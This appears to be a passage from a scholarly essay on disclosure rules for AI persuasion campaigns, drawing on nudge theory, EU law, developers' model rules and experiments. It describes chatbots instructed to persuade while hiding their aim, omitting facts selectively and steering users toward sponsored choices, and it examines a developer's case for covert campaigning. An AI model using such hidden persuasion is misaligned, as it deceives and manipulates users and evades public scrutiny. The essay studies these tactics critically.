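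De Marco and Douglas set aside policies aimed at whole populations because they raise further questions. One arises because a campaign can decide a close vote without overpowering anybody. Persuading two voters in a hundred may be enough, and both might have been able to refuse. Voters would therefore also need some way to challenge the campaign before it succeeded.

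## Deciding what must be disclosed

The fourth test for an AI persuader is whether its operator has told people what they need to know, since voters can't challenge a campaign they don't know about. People can resist some influences without noticing them, so the case for openness needs grounds other than helping people resist. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of experiments, gives two. The first is that an influence that works outside a person's awareness may manipulate them and threaten their autonomy. The second is that citizens of a democracy expect to be able to examine their government's aims and methods, and hidden influence calls its legitimacy into question. Any citizen can object on the second ground, even one the campaign never contacted, while only the person who was influenced can object on the first.

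### The publicity principle

Thaler and Sunstein borrow their answer from John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people should be able to know and accept the principles behind their society's institutions, knowing that everyone else accepts them too. Their publicity principle, which Hansen and Jespersen (2013) examine in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, applies this idea to single policies. It forbids a government from adopting any policy that it could not, or would not, justify openly to the people it governs.

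Thaler and Sunstein give a practical reason and a moral one for the principle. A government that relies on a policy it can't defend risks serious embarrassment if the policy becomes public. It also fails to respect the people it governs, because it treats them as tools, much as a liar does. They recommend the principle to private institutions as well, so a developer can't claim an exemption because it isn't a government.

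The principle rules out methods that work only if listeners don't find out what others were told. Suppose an AI system tells one group of voters that a halt to AI development would last six months and another group that it would be permanent. The developer could not defend both statements in front of both groups. But it could probably defend telling one voter about the risk to jobs and another about the risk of war, if both risks were real and the system had described them fairly.

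A developer that sincerely thinks it is preventing a catastrophe can pass this test too easily. As Thaler and Sunstein first state it, the principle requires an institution to be willing to defend its actions if challenged, but not to disclose anything beforehand. Hansen and Jespersen object that this is compatible with straightforward paternalism. The developer may be quite willing to defend a secret campaign, and may even look forward to doing so once the halt is in place. It may also be unable to defend the campaign in detail, since nobody on its staff will have read most of the conversations.

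In some of their examples, Thaler and Sunstein go further. They say that a government that changes the default for organ donation should not be secretive about it, and that officials who use clever wording should be "happy to reveal both their methods and their motives". They tend to think subliminal advertising would be unacceptable even if the government announced it in advance, because the manipulation would still be "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". So they want people to be able to detect the influence as well as hear about it.

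### Announcing a method and detecting each use

Bovens explains this verdict by distinguishing type transparency from token transparency. Suppose a government splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with people who have poor diets. If it announces that it uses subliminal images to improve public health, it has type transparency, since people know what kind of influence is in use. Token transparency would require that viewers could also detect each use. A government can announce its nudges and its subliminal images equally well, so type transparency can't explain why Thaler and Sunstein accept one and reject the other. The two differ in token transparency, because a customer can see how the food is arranged, while a viewer needs special equipment to find the carrots.

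Bovens requires only token transparency in principle, meaning that a watchful person could work out what a particular nudge is for and blow the whistle if the government exceeded its mandate. He does not demand a notice beside every nudge, such as a billboard next to the cafeteria line explaining that the healthy snacks come first because many customers are trying to lose weight. He thinks such notices would weaken nudges, which "work best in the dark". Allowing subliminal images would be like signing a blank cheque, because the government could use the same technique to advertise itself before the next election.

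Bovens accepts that experts with the right equipment could presumably catch a government doing this, but he thinks it important that ordinary people could also notice it if they decided to be watchful. His reason is that, although a majority may give the government permission to nudge, the minority who voted against it should at least be able to see when it is happening to them.

Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, agree that a notice for every nudge would be absurd. Governments don't announce every law each time it becomes relevant. They discuss the political philosopher Andreas Schmidt's proposal that people should be able to detect a nudge and understand its purpose "with not unreasonable effort and understanding". This improves on Bovens's version, since someone with unlimited time could in principle detect almost anything.

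Being able to detect an influence is still not enough if you can't resist it. Ivanković and Engelen discuss an example from Christian Coons and Michael Weber, in which someone tells you that he is about to inject you with a love potion against your will. The warning doesn't make the injection permissible, and it may make the experience worse, because you could notice yourself losing control. Likewise, if people couldn't resist an AI system's persuasion, the developer couldn't make it permissible by describing the system, however frankly.

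### Matching disclosure to the kind of nudge

Hansen and Jespersen think Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that influence be visible would rule out too many nudges, including one of Thaler and Sunstein's own favourite examples. Stripes painted before a dangerous curve on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago make drivers feel that they are speeding up, so they brake, and few notice why. Anyone who arranges a road or a form will influence people in ways they can't see. Hansen and Jespersen therefore divide nudges into four kinds and propose a different degree of openness for each.

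They call a nudge transparent if the people it affects can reasonably work out, from the nudge itself, what it is for and how it works. They also separate nudges that affect automatic behaviour from those that affect reflective choices.

| Kind of nudge | Example | What the planner owes people |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent, affects reflective choice | A driving licence form that makes applicants answer yes, no or undecided on organ donation | Responsibility for the mild disturbance |
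| Transparent, affects automatic behaviour | Illusory speed bumps painted on a street | Willingness to defend it publicly, and an easy way to complain |
| Non-transparent, affects automatic behaviour | Smaller plates in a staff canteen | Active disclosure of aims and methods, a basis in democratic procedures and possibly general consent |
| Non-transparent, affects reflective choice | A doctor's subtle framing of the risks of a treatment | Each person's explicit consent to that particular use |

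The illusory speed bumps show that planners can be responsible for a nudge's side effects as well as its first effect. Drivers on a half-mile stretch in Philadelphia had averaged 38 miles an hour, 13 above the limit. A month after the city added the illusions, they averaged 23. But if local drivers learned to ignore fake bumps, some might also ignore real ones, and Hansen and Jespersen would hold the planners responsible. An AI campaign could have a similar side effect if people who discovered its hidden purpose stopped trusting honest chatbots about the same danger.

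Hansen and Jespersen apply their strictest requirement to nudges that leave people thinking about a choice, because people are held responsible for what they then decide. Nobody blames a diner for eating what fits on a small plate. But when a patient decides on surgery after a doctor has slanted the risks, everyone, including the patient, holds her responsible, although the doctor did much to produce the decision. For this kind of nudge, Hansen and Jespersen do not accept even active disclosure and general consent as sufficient.

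A covert AI campaign belongs in the same row as the doctor. The voter reflects throughout the conversation, but she can't work out what the system is trying to achieve or how it chooses what to tell her. Afterwards, she will defend her new opinion as her own. If the operator explained the aim and the method clearly enough for her to follow, the campaign would move from the strictest row toward the most lenient one. Openness may therefore matter more in AI persuasion than in a canteen, where the plates influence people without their thinking about it.

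Hansen and Jespersen would sometimes permit hidden framing, on the basis of general consent, to make people obey important laws when breaking them could directly harm others. This exception applies to laws that a democracy has already made, so it doesn't cover a rescue campaign for a new law, even if the developer argues that reckless AI companies threaten everyone.

In notes for a panel in Paris, Pelle Guldborg Hansen (2017) revised the definition to require that people also be able to infer who designed the influence. The designer is usually obvious in a staff canteen but could be anyone in a chat window. Hansen also treats transparency as an empirical matter that depends on what the people affected can understand, so an operator can't establish it just by publishing a technical document.

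### What watchfulness asks of citizens

Bovens's standard depends on a watchful person, but he doesn't explain how watchful she has to be. Ivanković and Engelen consider letting planners use only nudges that an average person would notice without special effort, but they reject this because it excludes useful nudges that most people would welcome. They also reject training everyone to spot every nudge. That would take enormous effort, and studies have found that even careful thinkers remain susceptible to framing. People also have good reason to want to make some choices without much thought, since it leaves them attention for other choices.

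Another possibility is to leave the watching to experts who warn the public. Ivanković and Engelen want such experts, but they think that citizens who relied on them entirely would have too little control over their own lives. In the version they defend, people can ignore most nudges most of the time and become watchful when something matters to them. For this to be realistic, a society needs four things:

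- Basic education about biases and choice architecture.
- A public registry of the government's nudges and their aims, perhaps on a website like the one that publishes British laws.
- Public debate about those aims, in which citizens can refuse further nudges if there are already too many to follow.
- Enough experts in different fields to expose what ordinary people miss.

All four conditions are harder to meet for AI persuasion. Ivanković and Engelen say a registry works best when the nudges it describes take fairly stable forms, so that people can recognise them. An AI system writes a new message each time it replies. Its operator could register the system's instructions and what it was trained to do, but a voter could not match a particular sentence to a registry entry the way she could match a road marking. Education would help her recognise loaded wording, but it would not tell her which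 facts the system had left out.

People also need some reason to become watchful. Ivanković and Engelen draw on Saghai's suggestion that people with strong, settled preferences tend to notice when something steers them against those preferences. A committed vegetarian might notice that a menu keeps steering her toward the steak. Few voters have preferences that settled about AI policy, so the people whose minds are easiest to change may also be the least likely to suspect they are being steered.

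Ivanković and Engelen drop the demand for transparency in some high-stakes cases. They argue that if fake potholes reliably slow drivers before a dangerous curve, the lives at stake justify painting them without telling anyone. Of the writers who value openness, they give the most support to someone who wants to save lives by secret means. A campaign to prevent human extinction would seem to have an even stronger claim to secrecy than one to prevent road accidents.

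But the exception covers only aims whose importance is obvious. Ivanković and Engelen require transparency in principle when it is uncertain which value should come first. Everyone agrees that drivers should stay on the road at a bend, but informed people disagree about whether halting AI development would save lives or cause deaths. Ivanković and Engelen also object to nudges that people notice only afterwards when the decision is weighty, such as buying a house, and a national decision to stop developing a technology is weightier still.

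### What a private conversation hides

It matters less if most customers never notice where a cafeteria puts its desserts, because a suspicious customer can look, ask the person behind her what he thinks, and send a photograph to a newspaper. In *Why We Misjudge the Nudge*, Hill quotes the economist Edward Glaeser's complaint that the public finds soft paternalism harder to monitor than hard paternalism. Defenders of nudging reply that an influence may be invisible to the individual at the moment of choice and still receive "careful public scrutiny".

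The public can scrutinize a campaign only if everyone can see the same material. A tailored AI campaign has no single message, so a journalist who sees one conversation can't tell whether it is typical. Two voters who compare their conversations may find different arguments, but they would expect that because they asked different questions.

The user sees every word the system sends her, and in that respect a conversation is more open than a subliminal image. But she can't see how the operator and the system chose those words. The operator's instructions are usually in a text that the system receives before the conversation starts, and training may have rewarded the system for changing people's minds. If a second model picks the most persuasive of 12 drafts, as in the experiments on reward modelling, she sees only that draft and isn't told about the others. She also doesn't know what personal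 data the system had about her, or why it raised the subject with her in particular.

Selection is easier to spot in a cafeteria than in a conversation with a chatbot. A customer can still see the desserts that the director has moved to the back. If a chatbot leaves out a fact, a voter who has never heard of it has no reason to notice that it is missing.

She could ask the system whether it is trying to persuade her. But its operator may have told it to hide this, as the researchers did in the petition experiments. Even an honest answer might be incomplete. If one model writes the drafts and another chooses between them, the first may have no information about why a particular draft was sent.

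A determined voter could open a second account, claim the opposite political views and ask the same questions. If the answers differed, she would have some evidence of tailoring, though she still wouldn't know the instructions behind it. Researchers could repeat this with thousands of invented voters and learn a good deal about the system's average slant, but ordinary people would then depend on well-equipped experts, which Bovens thought insufficient. A single voter can unmask the influence only if the operator tells her things she can't find out on her own.

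### Four things an operator could disclose

An institution can disclose only part of how it influences people. Ivanković and Engelen point out that a government might announce a nudge's goal but stay vague about when it will use the nudge. The operator of a persuasive AI could disclose that the speaker is an AI, who sponsors it, what its goal is, and how it selects its arguments.

Identity disclosure means telling users that they are talking to an AI. It helps them interpret the conversation. A person who seems to remember a user's worries and answers at once with ten well-phrased points must have taken some trouble over that user, but a machine can do the same for a million people at a time. Users who know this may be less impressed, but the disclosure doesn't show them which way the system is pushing them.

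The sponsor's name lets her look for a motive. A safety charity could run a chatbot that argues for strict limits on powerful AI, and so could a company whose competitors would suffer most from those limits. Their arguments might be identical and even correct. But she would want to check them more carefully if she knew the sponsor stood to profit, just as Parmer's television viewer would want to know who pays Dr. Smog.

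The aim is what the operator wants the user to believe or do. Disclosing it matters most when the system works toward that aim gradually. If a chatbot opens by asking a user whether she enjoys woodland, she will hear the question differently when she already knows that the chatbot is meant to get her signature on a petition about trees. A sponsor's name often hints at the aim but doesn't always reveal it, since a company could sponsor a neutral information service as well as a campaign.

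How the system selects its arguments is the hardest part to disclose and often the most important. A listener would want to know whether it looks for evidence on both sides, whether it chooses replies for their accuracy or for their predicted effect on her, and what information about her it uses to choose them. Telling people the system's aim and method, which is called intent disclosure, may embarrass the operator. "We choose whatever is most likely to change your mind" describes reward modelling fairly accurately, but few campaigners would want to display it at the top of the screen. Under the publicity principle, an operator who is unwilling to show listeners that sentence has a reason to change the method.

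### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people are informed they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must get this information clearly and no later than the first interaction. The requirement does not apply when it is obvious that they are dealing with AI, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

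The duty applies to providers, which are usually companies that develop a system and offer it under their own name, but also include organisations that build a chatbot for their own use. It also covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. A developer running a rescue campaign from California would therefore have to follow the rule when it talked to European voters.

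Article 50 also covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI system to produce the text must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule would cover some campaign articles, but probably not private conversations, because they aren't published.

The Commission says that these duties should reduce deception and "manipulation at scale" and help people make informed decisions. They can do only part of that. A chatbot could introduce itself as an AI and then argue one side of a question for a quarter of an hour, on behalf of a sponsor it never names, without breaching the duty to identify itself. (The guidelines themselves are not binding. In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) planned to approve their content first and adopt them formally once all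 the translations were ready.)

Article 5(1)(a) of the same Act instead bans certain uses of subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article makes no exception for operators who announce the technique, which fits Thaler and Sunstein's view that announcing subliminal advertising would not excuse it.

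Good intentions are no defence under this article if the effect is distorting enough, but the condition about harm could make the article hard to apply to a rescue campaign. The developer would say that a halt prevents harm. An opponent might answer that a halt delays medicines and that patients will die. A court that took up this argument would have to form a view on the policy dispute before deciding whether the persuasion was illegal.

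The EU's law on political advertising, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, requires much more information. Most of it has applied since October 2025. It covers messages designed to influence a legislative process as well as those about elections, so a paid campaign for an AI bill could fall under it. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and mentions the vote or legislative process it concerns. A sponsor that uses personal data to target people online needs their explicit consent, and those people are entitled to an explanation of the main targeting criteria, including any use of AI in the targeting.

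These rules would reveal the sponsor and much of the aim. It is less clear whether they cover a conversation, because the law fits messages that someone pays to place in front of an audience, and a chatbot writes its replies only after the voter asks her questions. Even if the whole conversation counts as an advertisement, the targeting rules mainly require an explanation of why she received it. They don't require the operator to tell her why the system chose one fact over another when it answered her third question.

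### What developers tell their own systems

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes something close to the publicity principle. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic also tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and never to deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. But a business that builds a product on Claude may have it use another name and keep the business's instructions confidential.

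The disclosure check is useful because it applies to every message, including those no human will read. But it is hypothetical, like the publicity principle, and the system itself makes the judgement. If training had made a system certain that only a halt could save humanity, it might be comfortable disclosing some very one-sided arguments. The check also can't catch an influence the system has no information about, such as another model's choice between its drafts.

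The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec restrict the method of persuasion more directly. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users toward the models' own agenda, including by emphasizing facts selectively or omitting viewpoints. It also forbids political messages that exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group for manipulative purposes, though it allows persuasive political writing for a general audience. The Model Spec therefore restricts tailored political persuasion even where disclosing that the speaker is an AI would satisfy Article 50. The scope of this restriction depends largely on what counts as "manipulative", since an honest argument can also be tailored to a particular listener.

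The table shows which of the four disclosures each set of rules covers. A dash means the provisions described above do not cover that disclosure.

| Rule | That it is an AI | Sponsor | Aim | How it selects arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Required, unless obvious | – | – | – |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | – | – | – | Bans some harmful methods, without requiring disclosure |
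| Regulation 2024/900, if a conversation counts as an advertisement | Only the use of AI in targeting | Required | Partly, through the label | Partly, through the rules on targeting |
| Anthropic's constitution | If someone sincerely asks | – | Claude's own check on its influence | Claude's own check on its influence |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | – | – | – | Bars manipulative tailoring of political messages |

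None of these provisions clearly requires an operator to tell a listener how its system chooses between arguments. The companies' rules come closest to addressing the question, but they are instructions to a model, and a company that wanted to run a rescue campaign could rewrite them.

### A notice for the rescue campaign

A developer who wanted to meet the fourth test could show people a short notice before the conversation starts. For a system like the one in the reward-modelling experiments, an honest version might read:

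> You are talking to an AI system. The company that built it also develops advanced AI and is paying for this conversation. It wants you to support a law halting AI development. The system will write several replies to each of your messages and send the one most likely to change your mind. It will use what you tell it about yourself.

This covers all four items and takes about a minute or less to read. It would also let a minister or a voter give something like the explicit consent that Hansen and Jespersen require, provided she understood it and could decline. Putting the same information in the terms of service would not be enough, because she would have no reason to think of it when AI came up during a conversation about a recipe.

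She still has to trust the operator's description in the notice, and the notice doesn't help citizens who never talk to the system. To help them, the developer could publish the system's instructions, what it was trained to maximise and the personal data it uses. It could also let an independent body draw a random sample of conversations and publish those whose participants agreed, with identifying details removed. People could then all inspect the same thing, as they can in a cafeteria. Journalists could check whether the system promised different things to different voters, and opponents could point out facts it repeatedly left out.

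The developer may object that opponents would study the published instructions and prepare their answers. They probably would, but opponents also do this when a campaigner makes a speech. The developer has a better case for withholding particular details, such as information that would help someone build a dangerous system. That would justify removing a few lines from the record, but not hiding who was running the campaign or what they wanted people to do.

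## Testing whether the influence survives disclosure

A developer could agree with everything in such a notice and still refuse to show it, because it expects the persuasion to stop working once people read the notice. Bovens made a similar claim about nudges when he wrote that they work best in the dark. If he was right, an operator has to choose between being open and being effective. Critics sometimes also infer that an influence is manipulative if it fails once people know about it. Researchers can test Bovens's claim by disclosing an influence to some people but not others and comparing the two groups, but such an experiment can't settle on its own whether the critics' inference is sound.

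### Trials of disclosed nudges

In most of the trials in *Transparency and nudging*, a 2024 review by Patrik Michaelsen, researchers nudged everyone but gave only some people a message explaining the nudge. In the largest group of trials, the nudge was a default, and people made real choices about charitable donations, extra work for little or no pay, or food. The default nearly always worked about as well with the message as without it, and a few messages made it work better.

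The one exception in that group comes from an online experiment with 1,098 people, reported in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?* (Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög, 2021). The researchers gave each participant a 50-cent bonus and asked whether they wanted to donate any of it to UNICEF. Without a nudge, 46.0 percent donated. When the researchers preselected a full donation, 61.7 percent did. When they also explained that preselecting an option is a way of influencing behaviour, the share fell to about 50 percent. On these figures, disclosure removed about three quarters of the default's effect.

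The evidence for that fall is thin. The reported p-value of 0.025 fits a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. Gråd and colleagues also tried two other nudges, telling people that about 80 percent of others donate and asking them what would be morally right. Across all three nudges, disclosure had no significant effect. It also didn't make people more likely to feel that the nudge was an attempt to manipulate them, though at least half of the participants felt that anyway.

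A later meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), seems to reverse Bovens's claim. It pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that disclosure moderately increased the behaviour the nudge was meant to encourage. But the increase was no longer significant among the few studies that included a group with no nudge. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether the message strengthened the nudge or persuaded people by itself. Michaelsen describes a trial in which the second explanation looks likely, because the disclosure message had its own effect, which was nominally larger than the default's. He calls the combination a "double nudge".

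Many participants did not take the messages in, either. In several trials, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what the message had said. In another pair of studies, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option by themselves, and a message pointing it out raised that share only to almost 60 percent. In one student sample, though, 71 percent spotted a default that nobody had mentioned. The "open" and "hidden" groups in these trials may therefore have known much the same things, which would help explain why they behaved alike.

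Participants also had reasons to go along with a nudge they knew about. The researcher was usually the one nudging them, often to do the researcher a favour, such as answering extra questions unpaid. People on online panels depend on researchers to approve their work. Explaining the nudge more clearly also makes the researcher's wishes more obvious to participants.

Michaelsen still thinks that if people strongly objected to nudges once they knew about them, some sign of it would have appeared in so many trials. That seems fair for small and uncontroversial choices, but researchers have tested little else. Defaults account for 88 percent of the effects that Bruns and colleagues pooled, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

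### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

The closest test of a persuasive AI comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They reused the method of Hackenburg and colleagues, including the instruction that the chatbot persuade with facts and not admit to persuading. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

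The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw an ordinary chat window. The second had to view a card for at least ten seconds before chatting. It carried the European Union's badge for AI-generated content and said that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation. For the third group, the card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and named the policy it would argue for. It quoted the main part of those instructions word for word and pointed out that they told the chatbot not to reveal its aim. The chatbot had no information about which group each participant was in, so it could not adjust its approach accordingly.

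Support for the policy rose by 12.6 attitude points in the first group, 13.1 in the second and 6.3 in the third. After adjusting for people's starting views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.06 points and could rule out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The fuller disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies, though the statistical model pulls the estimates for individual policies toward the average.

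People in the third group sent slightly more messages than the first group (3.4 against 3.0) and spent longer in the conversation, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They were more likely to say they had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments or thought of facts that contradicted them. In the chats, 15.5 percent of them wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1 percent of the first group. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt about five points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but they weren't significantly angrier.

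They also thought less of the campaign. They rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale than the group that saw only the label, and their support for penalising it was 0.35 points higher. These differences are modest, and their average acceptability rating was still about 4.5, slightly above the middle of the scale, so most of them did not turn against the campaign when they learned what its chatbot was for.

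Rauchfleisch and Jungherr state several limits. They chose policies on which AI had moved people strongly in the earlier study, so all the shifts are probably larger than they would be for policies in general. They tested one model and one style of persuasion, on people in one country. The disclosure was a package, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated aim from the effect of the method or the secrecy. People may pay less attention to such warnings as they get used to them. And everyone had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas people outside an experiment could read the warning and leave. (Very few participants left on seeing a card, but they were there for pay.)

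An operator could also write a false disclosure. The researchers quoted the chatbot's real instructions, but a listener cannot check whether a campaign has done the same. The researchers therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Labels that change little

The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Of the group that saw no label, 98 percent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent remembered seeing a label. European law doesn't require an AI system to be identified when it is obvious that it is one, as it was to nearly everyone in this experiment.

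But whether a speaker is an AI or a human may not matter much to persuasion, even when people are unsure which it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier studies. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations meant to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and found them about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. Participants in the second study did hold different beliefs about the speaker, so prior knowledge can't explain the result. People seem to judge an argument in much the same way whichever they think is making it. Labels could still help in a news feed, where readers may have no idea what produced a text.

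A label can also fail when it tells people something they didn't know. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would produce a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. People who used an ordinary search engine, with sponsored books at the top of the results, chose one 22.4 percent of the time. With a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first, the figure was only slightly higher, at 26.8 percent. When the researchers told the chatbot to push the sponsored books, it was 61.2 percent.

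In another version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". Still, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled version, and the difference was not significant. But the data are also compatible with a fall of ten points, so this is weaker evidence than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result for the AI label. The labelled version also ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with a separate batch of participants.

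Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as information about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot talked. This fits what the chatbots did. The technique most strongly associated with success was adding caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books, followed by describing those books briefly and flatly. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" tag on one book cannot tell from it that the chatbot has talked down the other four. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

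The last version bears most directly on Bovens's remark. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide that it was persuading, only 40.7 percent of people chose a sponsored book. Concealed persuasion was less effective than undisguised persuasion, apparently because a chatbot that has to seem neutral can't praise one book at length and dismiss the rest. But it was harder to detect. The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. Their average accuracy was 9.5 percent with concealment, 17.9 percent with undisguised persuasion and 35.1 percent with the warning and labels.

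### What openness costs a campaign

A campaign that discloses its use of AI may lose goodwill even if it loses no persuasive power. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. Each participant then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to discuss it with them. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform people or change their minds, and in whether participants would talk to a human or an AI chatbot.

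People judged the campaign more harshly if it was meant to persuade them, and more harshly still if it also used AI. Persuasive intent had the larger effect on how much they felt their freedom of opinion was threatened, adding 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. Using AI had the larger effect on their opinion of the organisation behind the campaign, lowering it by 0.55 points in the United States and 0.48 in Britain, compared with 0.38 and 0.40 for persuasive intent. Neither effect made the other worse, and in Britain using AI had a smaller effect when the campaign was already trying to persuade.

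This seems to conflict with the July experiment, where the AI label did the campaign no harm. But the two studies made different comparisons. In the survey, people in effect compared a chatbot with a human canvasser. In the experiment, everyone talked to a chatbot and nearly everyone knew it, so any dislike of AI campaigning would have affected all three groups equally. The survey also measured reactions to a description of a conversation, and people may be less critical after a pleasant chat than they expect to be. People were no less willing to talk to the AI than to the human.

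Hidden influence may do a persuader more harm when it is discovered than disclosing it at the start would have done. In some of the trials Michaelsen reviewed, people thought no worse of someone who told them about a default beforehand, but thought worse of someone whose default they learned about afterwards. In the shopping experiment, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. When the researchers revealed what the chatbot had been doing and offered the swap again, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had pushed the sponsored books, and hardly at all among people who had used the search engine. The fall was just as large in the group that had seen the labels. The developer of a rescue campaign should expect somebody to expose it eventually, which could also harm other people who argue for a halt.

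### Why a default and a conversation respond differently

The table compares the main results. Its last column is a rough guide, because the margins of error are wide and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot.

| Influence | What people learned | Effect when undisclosed | Effect when disclosed | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default donation (Gråd and colleagues) | That preselecting an option affects behaviour | 15.7 percentage points above no nudge | 4.1 | About a quarter |
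| Chatbot promoting books (Salvi and colleagues) | That it would promote some books, and which ones | 41.2 percentage points above chance | 35.5 | 86 percent |
| Chatbot arguing for a policy (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | That it was an AI | 12.6 attitude points | 13.1 | All of it |
| The same chatbot | Its aim, method and instruction to hide the aim | 12.6 attitude points | 6.3 | Half |

Most defaults in other trials lost none of their effect when disclosed, so the first row is not typical. One likely reason is inertia, since an employee who has had a pension default explained to her still has to fill in a form to change it. If she takes the default as advice, the explanation may also strengthen its effect, as De Marco and Douglas suggested. She learns nothing in either case that makes the pension plan look worse.

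In a conversation, by contrast, the listener has to decide how much to trust what she hears, and that depends partly on the speaker's aim. If she believes a chatbot is summarising a policy fairly, she will take many favourable facts as a sign that the policy is good. Once she learns that the chatbot would have argued for the policy whatever the facts were, the same facts are weaker evidence that it is good. Explaining a default rarely changes a person's evidence in this way.

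A disclosure's effect also depends on how much it tells people that they didn't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite older advertising research, which found that disclosure changes people's responses when it reveals an intention they hadn't recognised, but does little when the intention is obvious. An AI label told people nothing new, and many people can spot a preselected box. But few would guess that a campaign had instructed its chatbot to hide its purpose. A larger share of people also took in this disclosure than in the nudge trials, with 79 percent remembering it correctly.

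The shopping result fits less well, since the warning there also revealed an intention. Perhaps readers didn't mind because they were choosing a free book, and a book that someone paid to promote may be as enjoyable as any other. A voter who has given up an opinion has more to lose if the chatbot was misleading her.

### Whether a weaker effect proves manipulation

The undisclosed chatbot's effect fell by half when people learned what it was doing. This drop doesn't show that the chatbot was manipulating them, because a reasonable listener would also have been less persuaded. A diner who learns that the owner's brother wrote a glowing restaurant review should discount it, even though every sentence in it may be true.

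A simplified calculation shows how large a reasonable discount can be. Suppose a voter thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, 60 percent of the relevant facts favour it, and if it is bad, 40 percent do. A chatbot gives her seven facts, the median number of checkable claims in the July conversations, and all seven favour the policy. If the chatbot drew them at random, seven favourable facts would be about 17 times as likely for a good policy as for a bad one (1.5 to the seventh power), and she should be about 94 percent confident that the policy is good. But if the chatbot looked only for favourable facts, it would have found seven either way, and her confidence should stay at 50 percent.

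A single strong, true fact can matter regardless of how the speaker came to choose it. A sensible listener would therefore discount the one-sided selection but still accept any fact that was persuasive by itself, and might well end up between no change and the full effect. The people in the third group may have done this. They argued more, stayed longer and still changed their views somewhat.

This explanation defends the arguments but not the operator's decision to hide the aim. If listeners who know the aim reasonably give the facts less weight, then listeners who don't know it give them too much. The operator has therefore persuaded them partly by hiding the aim. Susser and colleagues would condemn that part of the influence because it is hidden, and Levy would too if the operator meant to mislead. The operator can fix this by disclosing the aim, perhaps without changing any of the facts.

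The third group may instead have moved too little. Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to resist when one feels pushed, whatever the merits of the case. If it caused the drop, the warning made people less responsive to good reasons, and the 12.6-point shift without disclosure might be closer to what the arguments justified. A developer who wanted to justify secrecy would prefer this explanation.

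The evidence for reactance is mixed. Anger usually accompanies reactance, but it barely rose in the July experiment. People in the survey felt that persuasive outreach threatened their freedom of opinion, but the survey asked about an opposing campaign on an issue they had chosen because it mattered to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think their results fit people recognising an attempt at persuasion and responding to it, but they can't establish this as the cause because they measured anger and counterarguing only after measuring attitudes.

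To help separate the two explanations, researchers could give the chatbot a mixture of strong and weak arguments, or true and false ones, and vary the disclosure as before. If people were discounting sensibly, the disclosure should mostly reduce the effect of the weak and false arguments, whereas if they were just being stubborn, it should reduce the effect of all the arguments equally.

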